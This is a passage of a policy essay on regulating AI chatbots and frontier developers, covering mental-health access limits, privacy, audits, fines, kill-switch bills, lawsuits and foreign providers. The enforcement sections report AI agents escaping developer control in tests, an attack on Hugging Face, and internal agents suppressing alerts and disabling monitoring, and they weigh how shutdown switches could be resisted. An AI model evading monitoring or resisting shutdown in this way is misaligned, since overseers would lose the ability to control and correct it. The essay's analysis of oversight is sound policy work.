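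There are reasons to make limits on chatbot access narrower than limits on gambling. Someone who gives up every chatbot may lose help with work or study, whereas a gambler loses little by giving up every betting site. A national self-exclusion register would also have to cover hundreds of services, including other software with a chatbot built in. A list of people who had excluded themselves for psychiatric reasons would also be far more sensitive than a list of gamblers.

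Federal law in the United States also restricts gun purchases on grounds of mental health. It bars people whom an authority has committed to a mental institution or formally found to be dangerous or incompetent because of mental illness; a diagnosis alone is not enough. *Preventing Gun Violence Involving People with Serious Mental Illness* (Swanson et al., 2013) examines what happened after Connecticut began reporting such people to the federal background-check system in 2007. Violent crime fell among the people barred, but they were only about 7 per cent of the seriously ill patients in the study, so the effect on violent crime overall was very small.

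Laws that respond to a recent danger have stronger evidence behind them, mainly that they prevent suicide. Connecticut lets the police remove guns from a person at imminent risk of harming someone, with a court hearing soon afterwards. *Implementation and Effectiveness of Connecticut's Risk-Based Gun Removal Law* (Swanson et al., 2017) examined 762 removals and estimated that the law had prevented one suicide for every 10 to 20 of them. The estimate depends on assumptions about how many of those people would otherwise have tried to kill themselves with a gun.

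This supports acting on what a person has recently done or said instead of on a medical label, but it does not support closing chatbot accounts. Taking away a gun saves lives because most suicide attempts with guns are fatal and most attempts by other common methods are not. Losing a chatbot has no comparable effect on whether an attempt is fatal, and the chatbot may have been helping. The Connecticut law also gives each person a hearing before a judge, which no company could do for 10 million flagged users. The Tumbler Ridge attack showed that even guns are hard to keep away from someone, and Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) describes the questions the attack raised about Canada's seizure rules.

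### Discrimination, privacy and lost support

A company that refused everyone with schizophrenia would probably break disability law in many places. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids businesses open to the public to use criteria that tend to screen out disabled people unless the criteria are necessary. A business may exclude someone who poses a direct threat to others, but only after an individual assessment based on evidence, and this exception does not cover danger to oneself. American courts disagree about whether the act covers a business that exists only online. Britain's Equality Act does apply to online services, and a company that treats someone badly because of something arising from a disability must show that the treatment was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

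Rules about conduct are easier to defend than rules about mental illness. A company can ban anyone who threatens a school, whatever their state of mind. A filter that looks for signs of mania falls between the two, because it reacts to what people write but mostly restricts people with a particular illness. The company would have a better case if the filter only changed the chatbot's answers and a person reviewed any stronger restriction.

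HIPAA, the main American medical privacy law, covers health providers, insurers and the firms that handle data for them, so most chatbot companies fall outside it. But Washington State's My Health My Data Act protects conclusions about health that a company draws from other information. European data protection law also treats such inferences as health data, which companies may process only on limited grounds. A flag for possible psychosis would probably count as health data under the Washington and European laws, even if it was wrong.

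In the first base-rate example, a company would hold a list of 10.6 million people marked as possibly psychotic or manic, 94 per cent of them wrongly. An insurer or an abusive ex-partner could do great damage with it. If the company failed, the list might also pass to a new owner, as the data of Character.AI's adult users is due to after the company's bankruptcy auction. A law that requires detection should therefore set a short deadline for deleting flags that reviewers dismiss, and forbid using the remaining flags for advertising, insurance or employment.

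People may also hide their symptoms if being honest could lead to losing access. Pilots face this choice, because a psychiatric diagnosis can end their careers. *Healthcare Avoidance in Aircraft Pilots Due to Concern for Aeromedical Certificate Loss* (Hoffman et al., 2022) surveyed 3,765 American pilots, and 56 per cent reported having avoided health care in some way for fear of losing their medical certificate. A chatbot account is worth less than a pilot's licence, but hiding a thought from a chatbot takes no effort, and users who feared a visit from the police would have a strong reason to do it. The filter would then have less to detect, and the chatbot could not respond by suggesting a crisis line.

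People who lost access would often have no better source of help. Stamatis and colleagues cite estimates that only 6.9 per cent of people with mental disorders worldwide receive effective treatment, and that nearly half of people with mental health conditions have used language models for help. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* cites an October 2025 survey in which more than a third of British adults had used a chatbot to support their mental health. One Ash user wrote that an urge to self-harm had gone away after a conversation. A rule that excluded this user would have removed that help and would not have made a therapist available any sooner.

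## Enforcement: inspectors, auditors, penalties and foreign providers

To enforce a rule, a regulator has to detect a violation, prove it, stop it and punish whoever is responsible, who may be in another country. The few frontier developers are easy to find, but their work is hard to observe from outside. Officials can try any chatbot service themselves, but there are thousands, and they will struggle to check them all.

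### Finding out

Regulators of frontier developers rely mainly on what the companies report. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Two federal proposals from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would do something similar. They published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026 and developed part of it into the FRONTIER Act in July.

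| | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California, in force since January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Great American AI Act draft | 15 days | $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | $1 million per violation per day |

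California and both federal texts shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident puts lives at imminent risk. Illinois's law, S.B. 315, is similar enough to the other two state laws that Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act lists all three as laws the bill is meant to override.

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. California counts a loss of control over a model as an incident only if it causes death or injury, which probably explains why a state official thought the attack on Hugging Face fell outside the reporting rule. The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control. But the reporting period starts only when the company learns of the incident, and in July OpenAI took nearly two weeks to learn of one.

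Employees may speak up sooner. Under the June draft, a worker dismissed for reporting a breach could get the job back with double back pay. The protection would cover only workers who reasonably believe that someone has broken federal law. Federal law forbids very little in AI development, so a researcher who reported a reckless but legal experiment might not be covered.

An official can test a consumer service by opening an account, claiming to be 15 and seeing how the service responds, but there are many services to test. People in Britain visit roughly 20,000 pornography services. Fifty testers each testing two a day would need 200 working days to cover them all once, and some sites would have changed their age checks by then. When a single user breaks a rule, for instance by lending out a vetted account, the state will usually learn of it only from the provider.

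### How many people are checking

| | Money | Staff | Legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | About $10 million for 2026 | Budget for about 40 | None of its own; it tests models under voluntary agreements |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year | Over 100 technical staff | None; developers choose whether to give it access |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | More than 125 | The Commission can demand documents, evaluate models, order a recall and impose fines |

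The British and European figures date from 2025. The CAISI figure of 40 assumes that each person costs $250,000 a year and that no money goes to computing. Placing three permanent inspectors at each of ten companies would take 30 of those 40 people. The US nuclear regulator, whose inspectors work on site, had about 2,800 staff for 94 reactors in 2025.

AI products also change much faster than power stations do. Between April and early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI alone released at least seven frontier models or new versions of them. In June, CAISI was testing Fable 5's safeguards and GPT-5.6's abilities within weeks of each other, and it also assessed Chinese models over the summer. A team of 40 could probably examine most major releases for a few known dangers, but it could not also monitor what each company does with its models internally, which is where the July attack began.

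The June draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its current funding, for three years, although Congress would still have to appropriate the money. CAISI could also charge fees to developers and auditors. It could pay experts up to the vice president's salary, a little under $300,000, but leading AI companies pay their best researchers several times that.

The EU AI Office is the only one of the three with real legal powers, but many of its staff work on other things, such as promoting the European AI industry. The British institute has the money and the testers but must ask developers for access. An ideal regulator would combine the EU office's legal powers with the British institute's money and testers.

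### Getting proof

California's experience with OpenAI shows how hard it is to investigate a company from outside. Attorney General Rob Bonta began looking into OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). According to the state's complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details about all the incidents. The complaint says OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

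This is one side's account of a dispute that a court has yet to decide. If it is accurate, California's attorney general learned less in four months than METR published in August. Prosecutors can force a company to hand over documents, but they have to know what to ask for, and few of them can interpret the logs of 1,200 AI agents. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department and the US attorney general obtain specialist auditors' full reports on request.

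Evidence against a chatbot is easier to collect, because a tester can save the conversation. But a chatbot's answers vary. If it breaks a rule in one in 200 conversations, a tester who holds 50 conversations has only a 22 per cent chance of seeing a breach, and would need about 600 for a 95 per cent chance. Software can hold 600 conversations cheaply, so a small office could test the most popular chatbots thoroughly by writing the software once and running it every month.

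### Private auditors

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (June 2026 draft) would have private firms, called independent verification organisations, do much of the inspection. CAISI would license them. An applicant would have to explain which tests it planned to use and how it would keep them up to date, and CAISI would have to find it independent of the AI industry.

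Within a year, every frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million would have to hire a licensed auditor, which would report to CAISI at least every six months. The auditor could see unredacted records, question staff and examine the company's systems. The company could impose narrow rules to protect its secrets, but the auditor would have to report any limits on its work.

The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own safety plan and the law, which is ordinary auditing, and would also judge whether the plan was good enough. Under the draft, that depends on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. There is no accepted method for weighing faster drug research against a small chance of an epidemic, so two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

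Auditors have a conflict of interest because the developers they audit choose and pay them. There are so few frontier developers that an auditor might have only three clients, and losing one over a harsh report would cost it a third of its income. Accounting firms have faced the same conflict. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there, and the next year Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. AI auditors would also have a conflict over future jobs, because many of the people who can test a frontier model learned how at an AI company and may hope to work for one again.

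The June draft leaves CAISI to write most of the rules on conflicts of interest. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act goes further for its annual compliance audits. It bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. A company could still replace a strict auditor with a more agreeable one the following year. It would be safer for the government to assign the auditors and pay them from the fees the June draft already allows it to collect.

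Three other parts of the June draft could weaken the audits:

- Licensed auditors would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless the victims proved wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms would take on the work without some protection of this kind, because one disaster could bankrupt them, but it means that a merely careless auditor risks only its licence.
- CAISI would have to revoke an auditor's licence if a model it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, apparently even if the auditor had warned the company. The FRONTIER Act lets the auditor keep its licence if it reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy.
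- One clause forbids any government to regulate a company's activity with information that the company gave CAISI under the section on its duties. Those duties include receiving audits, and another clause tells CAISI to refer problems it finds in them for enforcement. A company's lawyers could exploit the contradiction.

Six-monthly audits are also slow for this industry. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and had replaced it with Mythos 5.2 by December, so a developer could release and replace a model between two reports. Both texts partly address this by requiring an extra report within seven days if an auditor decides that its earlier conclusions no longer hold, but neither requires developers to wait for the auditor before releasing a model.

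A safety group complained that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Scott Peters, a Democrat who supported the draft and now co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, said in the sponsors' announcement from Congressman Jay Obernolte that advice from researchers and advocates had improved it. The FRONTIER Act is stricter about deadlines than the draft but requires licensed auditors at fewer companies. Only those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need one. A company with $500 million in annual revenue that had spent $1 billion on AI would need only an ordinary compliance audit.

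The six companies that promised the White House to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 will choose them without any licensing system at all.

### Stopping a dangerous model

Several members of Congress want to create a proper legal basis for the kind of power that officials used against Anthropic in June. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them off (Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026)).

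The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario", defined as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend (Rozen, 2026, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*). Read broadly, this definition might cover many of the 80 incidents in OpenAI's tests, but a court might read it more narrowly because the sponsors have in mind models that endanger human life or the economy. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that proposals for kill switches don't make clear who may use them, what they shut off and when that is justified.

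Before ordering a model shut down everywhere, an official should have to try stopping only the group of agents that is misbehaving, if there is time. A frontier model may run in dozens of data centres, some belonging to cloud companies, and a hospital or a bank may depend on it, so stopping it everywhere would do far more damage than stopping one group of agents.

The switch also has to work against a system that resists it. In October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, a report Bonta cites in his complaint (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A shutdown command that passes through software the agents can edit may therefore fail when it is most needed. Cutting the network connection or the power is more reliable. Hackers could also use a remote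 switch to disable a service that many people rely on, so it should take two authorised people to operate.

Officials could abuse a shutdown power to punish a company that had offended the president, or to help its competitor. The FRONTIER Act has the more developed safeguards against this. Besides the time limits and the right to a hearing, it would require each order to describe the danger, the conditions for lifting the order and any repair the government would accept. The commerce secretary would have to justify the order at the hearing and lift it once those conditions were met. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

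These safeguards would have helped Anthropic in June, when officials explained their evidence only verbally. The safeguards' weakest point is that the secretary must consult the department's new under secretary for AI security but may overrule that official. A politician could therefore suspend a model against the advice of the person best placed to judge it. Congress could require both officials to sign any order that lasts longer than a few days.

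Congress would also need to reconcile the two bills, because a separate power for Homeland Security would conflict with the commerce secretary's exclusive procedure under the FRONTIER Act.

With consumer services, a regulator rarely needs to act within hours, and an ordinary court order against one feature is usually enough. The exception is a service that is encouraging people to kill themselves.

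### What $1 million a day means

A fine of $1 million for each day of a violation would take 73 per cent of the daily revenue of a company that brings in $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. For a company that brings in $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, the same fine would take 0.73 per cent.

| Penalty | Share of $500 million yearly revenue | Share of $50 billion yearly revenue |
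|---|---|---|
| California, one violation at $1 million | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| New York, one repeat violation at $3 million | 0.6% | 0.006% |
| Federal texts, $1 million a day for 30 days | 6% | 0.06% |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order at $10 million a day for 30 days | 60% | 0.6% |
| EU AI Act, maximum | About 3.5% | 3% |

Suppose a new model would increase the larger company's revenue by a tenth, or $13.7 million a day. If the company released the model illegally and paid a fine of $1 million a day, it would still gain $12.7 million a day. Even the $10 million penalty for defying an emergency order would leave it $3.7 million. For the smaller company, a tenth more revenue is only $137,000 a day, so a $1 million fine would far exceed the gain. A flat fine therefore deters smaller companies, which are the least likely to have the most dangerous models.

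Fines can add up if a company commits several violations at once, and companies also care about their reputations. The federal texts would let the attorney general ask a court to order a company to comply. Wilfully breaking an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would be a crime, and an executive who can ignore a $10 million fine will take the risk of prison more seriously. But for ordinary breaches, such as filing a late report, a fine set as a percentage of revenue is fairer. The EU's 3 per cent would cost the larger company $1.5 billion, about as much as four years of daily $1 million fines.

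The FRONTIER Act would set a much smaller penalty for failing to register, which is enough because the form takes only an afternoon. A large developer would have to file a yearly statement of its owners and contacts to develop or operate a frontier model, and would pay $10,000 for each day it did either without filing.

Regulators have hardly used the frontier laws so far. California does not appear to have announced any fines under S.B. 53 in the law's first eleven months, New York's law has not yet taken effect, and the European Commission has been able to fine model providers only since August. A bill in the New York State Senate would amend that state's law to add rules for outside verifiers. Regulators of consumer services have been more active. In December 2025, for instance, Ofcom fined the Belize-based AVS Group £1 million because its pornography sites lacked proper age checks.

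A percentage fine works less well for small services, because 3 per cent of almost nothing is too little to deter them. They may also be unable to pay a large flat fine. California could in theory claim $50 million for one negligent fault affecting 10,000 children, which is well above the winning bid for Character.AI's whole platform.

### Lawsuits after the harm

On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The state alleges that the company misled the public and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and it calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to declare OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance and order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and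 said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

News reports describe claims under general law on public nuisance and unfair business practices, rather than under the penalty clause of S.B. 53. General law has no compute threshold or list of reportable incidents, so a company cannot escape these claims by staying just outside a definition. The claims would also probably survive if Congress overrode the state's frontier law, because both federal texts preserve state laws that apply to everyone. Having to give up profits could also cost a large company far more than $1 million.

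The main disadvantage is time. California counties and cities won a public nuisance case against makers of lead paint, but it began in 2000 and ended in a $305 million settlement in 2019. Anthropic and OpenAI now replace their best models within months. The lead paint case shows that California's courts can be receptive to the theory, but other courts have been more sceptical. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids.

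The profits would also be hard to calculate. OpenAI earned nothing directly from the test that went wrong, so the state would have to show how much of the company's income came from cutting corners on safety.

In June, the Florida Attorney General sued both OpenAI and Sam Altman personally over the dangers of ChatGPT. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the state wants up to $10,000 per violation. The total would depend on how a court counted violations. It could be up to $10,000 for a single misleading statement, or up to $1 billion if each of 100,000 users counted as a violation. Companies cannot plan for a risk that uncertain, but they can read and follow a safety rule.

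Liability is therefore more useful alongside licensing than in place of it. It covers harms that legislators did not foresee, and a lawsuit can force a company to disclose internal documents. But OpenAI's objection to being singled out has some merit, because a suit punishes the company whose accident became public, while a rule would apply to its competitors before they had accidents.

### Providers abroad

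A regulator has the most influence over foreign companies that want to do business in its country. The EU's AI Act requires most foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in Europe, whom the Commission can question, but this does not give inspectors access to a data centre in Beijing. A Western regulator can test a Chinese frontier developer's finished model but has to rely on the company's own account of training and internal use.

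The next best target is a domestic company that helps the foreign one. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind anyone who knew of it and acted together with the developer. The commerce secretary could probably use such an order to stop an American cloud company from offering a Chinese model in partnership with its maker. The order would be harder to apply to a company that downloaded the open weights and ran them without the maker's help.

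Italy's dispute with DeepSeek in January 2025 shows the limits of this approach. The Italian data protection authority questioned the Chinese company about its use of personal data. DeepSeek replied that European law did not apply to it, and the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app disappeared from Italian app stores the same week, but anyone in Italy could still download the model's weights.

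Small foreign services are even harder to reach, because many have no office, staff or bank account in the country. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer its requests for information. 4chan refused to pay and challenged Ofcom in an American court. Ofcom can ask British courts to order payment companies, advertisers and internet providers to cut off such a site. A regulator could do the same to a foreign companion app that ignores age limits, but users could get round a block with a VPN, and the operator could reopen under another name within days. Officials with limited time will do better to pursue the few services that most children use and ask search engines and app stores to stop listing the rest.
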